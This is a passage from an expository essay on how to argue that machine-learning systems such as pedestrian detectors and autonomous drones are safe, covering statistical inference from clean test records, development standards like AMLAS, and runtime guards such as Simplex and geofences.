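Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other direction, and asked what somebody who knows nothing else about a system should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. They gave every possible failure rate λ the same initial weight. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after the clean run each rate keeps a weight proportional to that number. Averaging over these weights, the chance of surviving another t hours is

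t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore support only even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion require observing a billion first. A clean run of a thousand hours is not very surprising even from a system that fails once every thousand hours on average, since such a system has a 37% chance of completing one.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that giving every failure rate equal weight is unrealistic, but argued that a different way of representing ignorance can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They also examined how confident an observer would have to be beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In their examples, the observer had to put that chance at 46% or more before the test, so the test raised it by at most four percentage points.

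### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before the first trial. Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with the test record by giving more weight to the failure rates that make the record likely. A textbook calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, but an engineer may only have grounds for saying "I am 80% confident that this fails less than once in a thousand trials". The usual advice is to choose a standard probability curve for the rest. Strigini writes in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that engineers who do this are pretending to know more than they do, and that the result can be seriously optimistic.

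Strigini and colleagues in London developed conservative Bayesian inference as an alternative. The engineer states only what the evidence supports, and the statistician finds the most pessimistic answer among all the curves consistent with those statements. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that this answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the engineer specifies more of the curve.

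Suppose that self-driving trucks in a mine have made 100,000 trips without a mishap, and the owner wants to know about the next million. The calculation goes like this:

1. From the design and the checks on it, the engineers are 93% confident that the trucks have no fault that could cause a mishap. They make no claim about how often the trucks would fail if the other 7% turned out to be true.
2. The statistician looks for the most harmful failure rate to assign to that 7%. If faulty trucks failed often, the clean record would almost rule them out. If they failed once in a billion trips, the next million would be fine anyway. The worst rate is in between, at about one mishap in 420,000 trips.
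3. At that rate, faulty trucks had a 79% chance of producing the clean record, while fault-free trucks were certain to. The confidence that there is no fault rises to 0.93 ÷ (0.93 + 0.07 × 0.79), or 94.4%.
4. Fault-free trucks will get through the next million trips, and faulty ones have a 9% chance of doing so. The total is 0.944 + 0.056 × 0.09, or about 95%.

With this prior, the record supports 95% confidence that the next million trips, ten times as many as in the record, will be free of failures. Without the prior, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts that chance at 9%, and gives 95% confidence for only about the next 5,000 trips.

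That looks like a very good deal until we notice that the engineers were 93% confident before a single truck moved. The 100,000 trips added two percentage points. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results for other cases show that the record does more of the work over shorter periods:

| Future use, as a multiple of the clean record | Prior confidence in no faults that gives 95% confidence in no mishap |
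|---|---|
| 10 | 93% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 7% |

### Staged deployment

Since a clean record supports a limited amount of further use, a company could start small and let each period of use justify the next. With 92% prior confidence, one clean vehicle-year supports five more. If those are also clean, the company has six clean vehicle-years and can run thirty more. Bishop and colleagues work out how fast a fleet can grow this way. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the first clean year supports about another year and a half of production and use. Opening another factory shortens that period, because a larger fleet uses up the supported vehicle-years faster.

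In this model, the total chance of a mishap across all stages is at most the original 8% doubt. That limit is only as reliable as the 92% confidence behind it, and a single mishap invalidates the argument.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, thinks companies should not rely on building up miles, phased deployment or "probably perfect" arguments. The slides for *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) conclude that "they won't work the way you hope they will". He particularly objects to testing for safety with nobody at the wheel, because it exposes the public to the danger while the company finds out how large it is.

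An example from Bishop and colleagues shows why this is a serious worry. Before testing on public roads, a developer is 80% confident that its cars cause no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, which is near the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers. After one car has driven for a month without a mishap, the developer can run three cars for the next month with at most a 10% chance of a mishap. Those three cars cover about 30,000 kilometres. At the human rate, the chance of a fatal accident over that distance is 0.03%, so the 10% limit is more than 300 times as high.

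Bishop and colleagues wrote their paper before Koopman gave the talk, and they thank Koopman for comments on earlier versions, but it contains most of a reply. The 10% is a worst case, and the real risk may be far lower. Companies already expand their fleets in stages, and with the calculation they at least know how much risk they are accepting. They can also keep adding evidence from simulation and analysis while the cars drive. Bishop and colleagues recommend using the method for a vehicle's whole life only in places such as mines and factories, and for cars on public roads only in the early period.

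The reply seems sound for the mine, where the surroundings are simple and the trucks rarely change. On public roads, Koopman's argument is stronger, because a regulator can hardly approve a driverless car on a guarantee that weak. A human safety driver would make the early stages safer, but the record would then cover the car and driver together, and someone would have to work out how the car would have done alone. Koopman proposes building up the safety case, rather than the mileage, in stages.

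### What can supply the prior for an opaque system?

Prior confidence has normally come from understanding the design. A reviewer who has read the brake controller's code and checked its formula might reasonably be 93% confident that it contains no dangerous fault. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that kind of understanding infeasible for machine learning.

Even for systems that engineers understood, the prior has sometimes been badly wrong. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) adds the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Even a little doubt about a reliability claim can greatly raise the expected failure rate. Strigini (2025) gives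 the example of a claim, held with 90% confidence, that a system fails once in ten million missions. If the other 10% allows one failure in a hundred, the average failure rate is about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt.

No one could credibly claim even a modest probability that the pedestrian detector is free of faults and never misses anybody. Its engineers could claim instead that its failure rate is probably below some small limit. That helps for a while, but the conservative calculation then treats the limit as the true rate. If they start from a limit of one failure in a thousand, the prediction stays at one in a thousand even after a billion trials without a failure, unless they find other evidence for a lower limit.

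Prior confidence might come from how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe, but the first cars of their kind have no such history. Simulated driving can also raise prior confidence, but it is another test record, so it relies on the same five premises and also on the simulator being realistic.

Zhao and colleagues propose getting the prior instead from the car's safety subsystems, which manufacturers commonly add to watch for danger and bring the vehicle to a safe stop. These subsystems are relatively simple and might not need machine learning, so engineers could check them by conventional methods. If the subsystems are enough to prevent accidents, engineers who are confident in them can be confident in the car's safety, even if they can't explain how the rest of it works.

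In their calculation, the test mileage needed depends on prior confidence in the car. If the subsystems justify 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, reaching 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. With only 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million. This is because 90% confidence means odds of 9 to 1 and 95% means 19 to 1, so the clean record only has to be about twice as likely from the very safe car as from one that just misses the target. Starting from 10%, the record has to be 171 times as likely.

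On city streets, though, such a subsystem would depend on a learned pedestrian detector. Bishop and colleagues accept that dangerous situations in traffic may be too complex for a simple monitor to recognise. They also point out that nobody can measure a monitor's value separately from the car it is in, because that value depends on which mistakes the learned part makes. A monitor that catches every mistake of one version might miss a new kind of mistake in the next. Zhao and colleagues' answer is convincing where a simple stop is nearly always safe and obstacles are easy to detect, as in a mine. For an ordinary car in traffic, they say that how to support a strong enough prior still needs investigation.

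### What a software update does to the record

Suppose that a car has earned its 69 million clean miles, and the manufacturer then installs new software. Treating the result as a new car with no history seems wasteful, but simply carrying the miles over assumes that the update did no harm. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many further clean miles the new version needs before engineers can again claim, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver:

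| Confidence that the new version is no worse than the old | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With a 1% doubt about the update, the new version therefore needs more than a quarter as many test miles as the old one did. With a 20% doubt, it needs more than twice as many. The new version can need more miles, even though the engineers have more evidence than when they started, because the calculation for the old version began with 90% confidence in its safety subsystems. The calculation for the new version assumes only that it is probably no worse than the old. If engineers can show that the subsystems still work with the new software, they can restore some of that confidence directly.

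More miles in the old version do not always strengthen the case for the new one either. Up to a point, they make it more credible that both versions are safe. Beyond that, an extremely good record for the old version makes it harder for the new one to be "no worse", and the cautious calculation gives more weight to the possibility that the old version was excellent and the update made the car less safe. Within the calculation, the only remedy is to drive the new version more, but the manufacturer may well replace it before the miles are complete.

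## Arguments from how the system was made

A clean test record proves little without prior confidence in the system, and engineers have often based that confidence on the care that went into building it. For the brake controller, a process argument might run like this:

1. The team followed the prescribed practices. For example, reviewers matched every line of code to a requirement, and testers ran every line at least once.
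2. Those practices tend to remove dangerous faults.
3. The controller is the kind of product for which that tendency holds.

If all of this is true, the controller probably has few dangerous faults left. An auditor can check from the records whether the team followed the practices. Showing that the practices work is much harder, because it takes evidence from many past projects. Most of those projects produced hand-written software, so we may learn little from them about neural networks.

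One practice is to run every line of hand-written code during testing, because a line that no test has reached could contain errors that the tests miss. But every neuron in a network runs on every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The pedestrian detector's team could therefore follow this practice exactly and learn nothing from it.

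### Why standards require rigour instead of a failure rate

Three widely used standards are DO-178C for aircraft software, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61508 for industrial equipment. All three require more rigorous work where a failure would do more harm. DO-178C assigns software a level based on the consequences of its failure. The level determines how many objectives the team has to meet and how independent the checks must be.

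IEC 61508 comes closer to setting a failure rate. The highest of its four "safety integrity levels" corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for equipment that runs continuously. But a software team reaches a level mainly by using the prescribed methods, and does not have to measure the failure rate.

*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) explains why software safety standards rely on the quality of the development work. Hardware wears out and corrodes, so manufacturers can use tests and industry records to estimate how often a part fails. Software fails because of mistakes in its specification or design, and testing cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that the most critical software needs.

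Some practising engineers think it is a mistake to assign software a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started running on 1 March 2016, it would have run for about 35,000 hours without a failure, then failed on 29 February 2020. A reviewer could find this fault in an afternoon by reading the code, which is a good argument for requiring reviews. But this argument doesn't apply to the pedestrian detector, because a reviewer can't find faults by reading its weights.

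### Does good process lead to safe software?

There is only thin evidence for the assumption that stricter processes produce software with lower failure rates. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, looked for signs that risk varies with the levels in the standards. In a 2001 paper that Habli and colleagues quote, he concluded that the evidence did not support the assumption, though he admitted that his assessment wasn't conclusive.

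Tim Kelly, a co-author of Habli's paper, and several colleagues have made the related criticism that a rigorous process gives confidence in its outputs, such as test reports and reviews, but someone still has to explain why those outputs show that the software is safe. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly observe that developers show software is fit for use mainly by appealing to the standards. The brake controller's records might show that independent testers ran 4,000 tests and logged every result correctly. This is a reason to believe the results, but if none of the tests involved a wet road, they don't show that the car will stop safely on one. Habli and colleagues call the inference from a good process to a low failure rate an "inductive gap". They want developers to fill it with an explicit argument about the product, in which each piece of evidence supports a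 particular safety claim.

Defenders of the standards usually reply that the industries that use them have good safety records. Aviation's record is excellent, but Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper that followed a 2014 workshop, finds this argument unconvincing. Careful developers might both follow the standard and build safe software, so their care could explain the safety. Nobody has properly measured the correlation between following a standard and safety, which would be hard because accidents are rare, standards change and some assessors are more lenient than others. Even if a standard worked for older systems, it might not work for more complex and autonomous ones.

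Participants at the workshop suggested that standards might also help indirectly, by teaching good practice, keeping incompetent companies out, and giving certifiers leverage to demand a safer design. Several also thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. If they are right, a record of compliance is partly evidence about the team. That is useful evidence, but a team that is excellent at flight software may have no particular skill with neural networks.

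Engineers were still arguing in February 2025 about whether following a process leads to reliable code. Derek Jones challenged the idea in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a thread on a system safety mailing list. The reply cited Tokeneer, an access-control system of roughly 10,000 lines that a company built with the US National Security Agency in an attempt to write bug-free software. The writer of the reply recalled that only two bugs had been found. This is impressive, but Tokeneer is one small project, and nobody built a second version by ordinary methods for comparison.

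Habli and colleagues accept that rigour makes test results and proofs more trustworthy, and that seems the right use for it. If a company cannot say which version of the detector it tested, or whether some of the test images were in the training set, its test record is worth very little. But a process argument alone can't support a specific failure rate, and its modest contribution to prior confidence is hard to quantify.

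### The six stages of AMLAS

Habli and Hawkins later worked on a method for learned components that addresses this criticism. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides development into six stages. Each stage ends with a written argument that connects the evidence to a claim, and the six arguments together form the component's safety case.

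| Stage | What it produces | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the learned component | The component meets these requirements in its stated environment |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for the model, and a review of them | The targets capture what the system needs from the component |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate data sets, and checks on them | The data are suitable for training and testing the model |
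| 4. Learning | The trained model, a log of design decisions, and the developers' test results | The model meets its targets on the developers' test data |
| 5. Verification | Results from independent tests | The model meets its targets on data that played no part in its development |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system, and a log of known errors | The system is still safe with the model installed |

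The claim in the first row is the main one, and the other five stages support it. It also depends on an assumption, explicit in AMLAS, that the engineers identified the right requirements for the whole vehicle. None of the later stages is designed to find a hazard that the engineers missed.

In the second stage, engineers turn requirements written in ordinary language into ones they can measure. One requirement in the guidance is that a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct position. A detector reports a position by drawing a rectangle, so engineers require the rectangle to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole person. A computer can check this for a million images. The choice of 10% is a matter of engineering judgement.

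The third stage comes closest to writing a specification. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as an encoding of the component's specification. A team that cannot define a pedestrian in pixels can still write down what the examples must include. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues), which presents an earlier version of the method, groups these requirements under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. In one of its examples, a system has previously failed with people pushing bicycles, as the Uber car did in Arizona. The team therefore requires enough pictures of people with bicycles, and an analyst checks that the training set has them.

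Picardi and colleagues also want a separate assurance team to collect the verification data and keep it from the developers until the model is final. This team should look for difficult and rare cases.

AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before anyone uses them. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with conventional components such as image classifiers, not large language models.

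### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so outsiders can't easily see how well a method like this works. One exception is the safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK with Swedish companies and released the code, the data and a safety case containing all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022).

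The operating domain is deliberately very easy. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. A radar detects objects, and when a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a person. A second network, the anomaly detector, then rejects images that do not resemble the training data. It is meant to stop the car from braking hard for something like a traffic cone, because braking hard could also kill someone.

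The team wrote 20 data requirements. The images had to show people at distances from 10 to 100 metres, at every angle and at speeds up to 15 km/h, and represent different ages and both sexes. The simulator offered eight suitable human figures, and the team ran each through 616 scenarios. Three of the figures, two men and a woman, went into the training data, two into the developers' test data and three into the verification data. This is a sensible way to keep the sets separate, but the network learned what a person looks like from only three figures.

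Engineers who had not worked on the model tested it on about 209,000 images. With the anomaly detector switched on, the results were:

| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Error in position within 80 m | at most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst |
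| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK's model met every requirement. For the last one, however, their results use a limit of 3%, while the requirement allows only 1%. One of these figures may be a slip, but SMIRK passes only if the mistake is the 1%.

Without the anomaly detector, the model made too many false detections. Switching it on fixed that but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Nearly all of the additional misses involved one figure, a male construction worker. He was not in the anomaly detector's training data, and it presumably flagged his work clothes as anomalous. The three figures in the verification data appear in almost equal numbers of images, so we can estimate from the published counts that SMIRK missed the worker in more than 8% of the images of him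 within 50 metres. This is above the 7% limit, but the average over all three figures hides it. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group and show that SMIRK meets the limits for them, but they do not discuss the worker.

The results for the worker were better when the team tested the complete system. SMIRK braked in time in all four main scenarios that included him. Across 25 scenarios with pedestrians, it braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for the spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids that stood in for harmless objects.

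Borg and colleagues are open about many other weaknesses:

- SMIRK is not designed to recognise people who are sitting or lying on the road.
- It often misses people who are partly outside the camera's view.
- The anomaly detector is so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres.
- Nothing appears in the simulator unless somebody puts it there, so the network has seen very few things that are not people.
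- Their industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

They also warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The safety case also doesn't connect its targets to any level of risk. The 93% target comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from an acceptable number of deaths, and the team then confirmed in their simulator that it was workable. Missing a person in one image need not matter, because the camera takes ten images a second, and a human driver is still in charge of the car. Even so, no calculation leads to 93% comparable to the one the brake controller's engineers could use to show that it needs 21 metres to stop.

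### What good data leave open

Even perfect data do not determine what a network learns. Training looks for a function that gives the correct answer for each image in the training set, in the hope that it will also be correct for other images. But infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples and give different answers for other images. The data requirements constrain the examples, but which of these functions the team ends up with depends on the network's design and the training procedure.

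SMIRK's developers found early on that the network could not tell people from simple shapes until they added some images of cylinders to the training data. If every object in the training images is a person, the rule "there is something on the road" works as well as "there is a person on the road". The network learned the wrong distinction even though the developers had labelled every pedestrian correctly.

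It is reasonable to reply that the process worked, because the team noticed the problem and fixed it. Under AMLAS, developers should repeat earlier stages when a test fails, and engineers improve ordinary software the same way. But the team found the problem by testing with shapes, which they could do because they had thought of shapes. For confusions that nobody has thought of, they have to rely on the verification data, which is just another test record.

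*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) traces the difficulty to the task itself. People's intentions for a system are richer and vaguer than anything they write down, and engineers call this difference the "semantic gap". More data can narrow the gap, but it is difficult to know by how much. The paper also cites researchers who built a convincing argument for a learned function. They had chosen a simple task and a simple type of model, and could establish some properties of both with high certainty.

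Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls for applicants to go beyond a good test score and put a numerical bound on how much worse a model might perform on new data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a research project is still investigating practical ways to set such a bound.

### New standards for cars and aircraft

For road vehicles, the main new document is ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence. Borg and colleagues described it as a future standard in 2022, and ISO published it in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO can later convert into a full standard or withdraw. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the conditions they meet. The second problem is more typical of pedestrian detectors,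 because a network that misses somebody usually hasn't malfunctioned.

Aviation is further behind. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, at work since 2019, is drafting a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year, and the two organizations then hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

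The draft adds a second development cycle for the learned part, covering its requirements, data, training and verification, and connects this cycle to the existing standards for aircraft software and hardware. Its central idea is "learning assurance", planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process until the model meets its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will apply only to levels C and D, where failures have less severe consequences. The committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. The experimental runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied is level A, so the first edition would not cover it.

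The FAA has approved a way of showing compliance for one small network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Its developer, Collins Aerospace, chose this application partly because a bad recommendation does little harm, since the pilot can ignore it. The network therefore needs only design assurance level D.

The FAA's main worry about the draft standard is that it concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model that ends up in the aircraft. This is similar to McDermid and Kelly's old complaint. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for the finished model's precision, expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and behaviour inside and outside its operating domain, and then to provide evidence that the deployed system meets them.

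## Arguments from guards and limits around the system

The FAA wants evidence about the finished model, but for a large network this evidence is hard to get. Engineers who make a containment argument try to manage without it. They assume that the learned component might do anything, and add a guard, a separate mechanism that checks the component's outputs during operation and overrides or stops it when they break a limit. The argument has four premises:

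1. Engineers can specify the dangerous outcomes.
2. The guard can detect that one of them is approaching.
3. The guard can bring the system to a safe state in time.
4. Engineers can show that the guard works without trusting the opaque part.

If all four are true, nobody needs to know why the component succeeds or fails. The argument also still holds after the component is retrained, when earlier test results may no longer apply. For example, if a drone cannot leave its permitted airspace whatever its network does, it still can't after the network is updated.

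### The Simplex design

The computer scientist Lui Sha and several colleagues described a general design of this kind, called Simplex, in 1998. The principle is to use a simple component to keep a complex one safe. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a sorting program:

1. A team has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, and a slow one that they have proved correct.
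2. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but a small verified program prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any item.
3. When the fast program finishes, the verified program goes through the list once to check that it is in order.
4. If the list is out of order, or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program does the sorting.

The final list is always correct, and Sha points out that this would be true even if a person did the fast sorting. The design works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

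Flight control is harder because a guard often can't tell whether a steering command is correct. But it can calculate what state the command would put the aircraft in, and it allows the command only if the simple controller could still keep the aircraft stable from that state. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a second one based on the Boeing 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The 777 should fly only in conditions that the older design can handle.

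Engineers also have to verify the connections between the two parts to ensure that the complex software cannot corrupt or delay the simple component. For example, a flawless backup is useless if it shares a computer with a neural network that takes up all the processing time.

### Runtime assurance for aircraft

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. The standards organisation ASTM International published a standard for it, F3269, in 2017 and a second edition in 2021. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe the design while the second edition was still in draft. With a neural network flying the aircraft, it works like this:

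1. An input manager checks the incoming data and passes on only what the guard can rely on.
2. The network, which the standard calls the complex function, calculates a command.
3. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the command itself, with a trigger threshold.
4. Below the threshold, a switch passes the network's command to the controls. Above it, the monitor selects a recovery function, and the switch connects that instead.
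5. The recovery function keeps the aircraft safe or brings it back to a safe state. The switch may then return control to the network.

Engineers have to set the threshold so that the recovery function takes over early enough to work, allowing for delays. They also have to prevent the system from switching rapidly back and forth between the network and the recovery function.

The standard's most useful idea may be coverage. For every condition in which the network is meant to operate, engineers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must build it or bar the network from operating in that condition.

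The guard must meet the assurance level that the network's function would otherwise have required. It is less clear how much assurance the network itself still needs. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance during design. Brat and Pai's NASA report, *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (2023), is stricter and recommends that adding a guard not remove any obligation to assure the system it monitors.

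According to *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009), existing aviation guidelines suggest that a level C main system with a level A monitor can achieve level A overall. The first edition of the new machine learning standard for aircraft will cover only levels C and D, so adding a level A monitor could let learned components take on more critical jobs, if regulators accept this approach.

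Some military aircraft already have a guard of this kind, an automatic system that warns the pilot of an imminent crash into the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond. Its design does not depend on explaining why pilots fly into the ground.

### A geofenced drone

The German Aerospace Center has studied a cargo drone with a geofence, a boundary the drone must not cross. If the drone crosses it, the guard ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. All four premises are easy to defend here. The dangerous outcome is crossing a line on a map, which a conventional navigation system can detect without using the network's outputs. Ordinary software can carry out the override, and engineers can assure that software in the usual way.

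They can even calculate the threshold, much as the brake controller's engineers calculated a stopping distance. A hypothetical drone flies at 25 metres per second, and its guard turns it back by banking at 30 degrees. The radius of the turn is

v²/(g·tan 30°)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This comes to 110 metres. If the guard takes one second to act and the position could be wrong by 5 metres, it has to intervene 25 + 110 + 5, or 140 metres, before the boundary. A tailwind of 10 metres per second would carry the drone about 80 metres further during the delay and the turn, so the engineers might choose 220 metres.

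Satellite navigation can also fail, but the safety argument still doesn't depend on the neural network. Brat and Pai describe a long-established method that detects a faulty signal by comparing redundant satellite measurements with one another.

The argument supports only the claim that the drone stays inside the fence, where it could still hit a farm worker or another aircraft. The German drone's safety depends partly on where it flies, since ending a flight does little harm over empty land.

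### A guard that may have no faults

Nuclear power offers the most useful answer to how much a good guard improves a system's failure rate. The Sizewell B reactor in England has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Either can shut the reactor down. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that the main software was free of faults, so its target was to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. It was at least conceivable to claim that the backup had no design faults.

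Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, work out what this allows engineers to conclude. They call a channel "possibly perfect" if there is some probability that it will never fail, however long it runs. If p is the probability that the main channel fails on a demand, and q is the probability that the guard contains any fault that could make it fail, the argument goes like this:

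1. The whole system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. A fault-free guard never fails, so this can happen only if the guard has a fault.
3. In the worst case, a faulty guard fails every time the main channel does.
4. The guard either has a fault or it doesn't, whichever emergency occurs. For known values of p and q, a failure of the main channel is therefore no evidence that the guard is faulty.
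5. The probability that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most p × q.

With p at one in 1,000 and q at one in 100, the limit is one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding another one in 100,000 for causes that could defeat both channels, such as a shared misunderstanding of what counts as dangerous. This brings the total to about one in 50,000.

The main channel can be a neural network because the calculation uses only its failure rate. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 trials without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 1,000. Engineers would need 150,000 such trials to support a claim of one in 50,000 by testing alone. The guard therefore reduces the testing needed, although the 3,000 trials depend on the same assumptions as any other test record.

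Improving the two channels eventually helps very little. If engineers reduce both p and q to one in 10,000, the product falls to one in 100 million, but the total stays just above one in 100,000 because of the allowance for common causes. Littlewood and Rushby accept that this may limit what anyone can claim for the most critical systems.

The engineers also won't know p and q exactly. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) continues this work, and Littlewood and Rushby sum up one of its results as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If engineers are 95% confident that p is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that q is too, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million. This result doesn't assume that their beliefs about the two channels are independent.

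The estimate of q is the least well supported. Littlewood and Rushby admitted in 2012 that nobody had experience of estimating such a probability. Engineers can prove mathematically that a simple guard meets its specification, but Rushby points out that the specification may be wrong, or may contradict itself, which would make it possible to prove anything. An estimate of one in 100 seems defensible for a geofence that several people have checked line by line, but it would be a guess for anything much more complicated.

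### Two learned channels

Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two neural networks in this way because, like separately written programs, the networks may fail together. If two pedestrian detectors each miss one person in 10,000, multiplying gives one joint miss in 100 million encounters. But some people are harder to detect than others. Imagine that all the misses happen in the hardest one in 1,000 encounters, perhaps with people half hidden by parked cars in heavy rain, and that each detector misses a tenth of the people in them. Each still misses one in 10,000 overall. The chance that both miss the same person is

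0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1

or one in 100,000, which is a thousand times worse than the multiplication suggested. This example is still generous, because it assumes that the detectors fail independently within the hard cases.

In general, the probability that both channels fail together is the product of their individual failure probabilities plus the covariance between how difficult cases are for one channel and how difficult they are for the other. The covariance measures how much the same cases tend to be hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers typically don't know this covariance and can't easily estimate it. Testing for joint failures directly would take about 300 million trials without one to support a joint failure probability of one in 100 million.

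Multiplying the probabilities is valid for a possibly perfect guard because whether the guard has a fault does not change from one encounter to the next. This argument does not apply to a second pedestrian detector, because nobody could credibly claim that it might be fault-free.

Diversity can still help. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus aircraft had flown an enormous number of hours with diverse flight control software, apparently without a critical failure where the diversity was in use. In safety case templates written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) calculate that if five learned sensors are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote would be right 99.1% of the time. This calculation also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. Bloomfield and colleagues expect errors caused by rain to differ enough between sensors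 to be detected by comparing them, but an object missing from all the training data could cause every sensor to make the same error.

### A car's guard also has to perceive

The hardest objection to containment is that many guards, like one for the car with the pedestrian detector, need the same ability that engineers don't trust in the system. A drone's guard can get the drone's position from a navigation receiver, but no comparable instrument locates pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby divide a self-driving car into a perception system, which builds a model of the surroundings, and an action system, which decides what to do. A conventional guard can check the actions, but if it relies on a model that leaves out a pedestrian, it will let the car drive into them.

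If the perception system misses one person in 10,000 and the guard uses its output, even a guard with no faults of its own leaves that rate unchanged. The miss is a common cause of failure for the system and the guard, so engineers have to add its probability to the product of their separate failure probabilities instead of including it in that product.

The timing of the Uber car's changing labels for the woman it killed in Arizona shows how a guard can be misled even when the sensors detect someone. Bloomfield and Rushby take these times from the official investigation:

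| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Laser |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Laser |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Laser |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Laser |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Laser |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Laser |

At 54 km/h, the brake controller's car has to start braking when it is 1.4 seconds from an obstacle. A warning of 5.6 seconds would be ample. But Uber's software never correctly predicted the woman's path, so a guard that relied on its predictions would not have detected the coming collision.

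A guard that ignores labels and brakes for any solid object may still brake too late for someone walking across the road if it waits until they are directly in front of the car. If it can't predict where people are going, it has to assume that anyone might step out. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about two metres in 1.4 seconds, so the guard would have to brake for everybody within two metres of the car's path. On a narrow city street, that could be most of the people on the pavement. To brake less often, the guard has to judge which of them are about to cross, which is again a perception problem.

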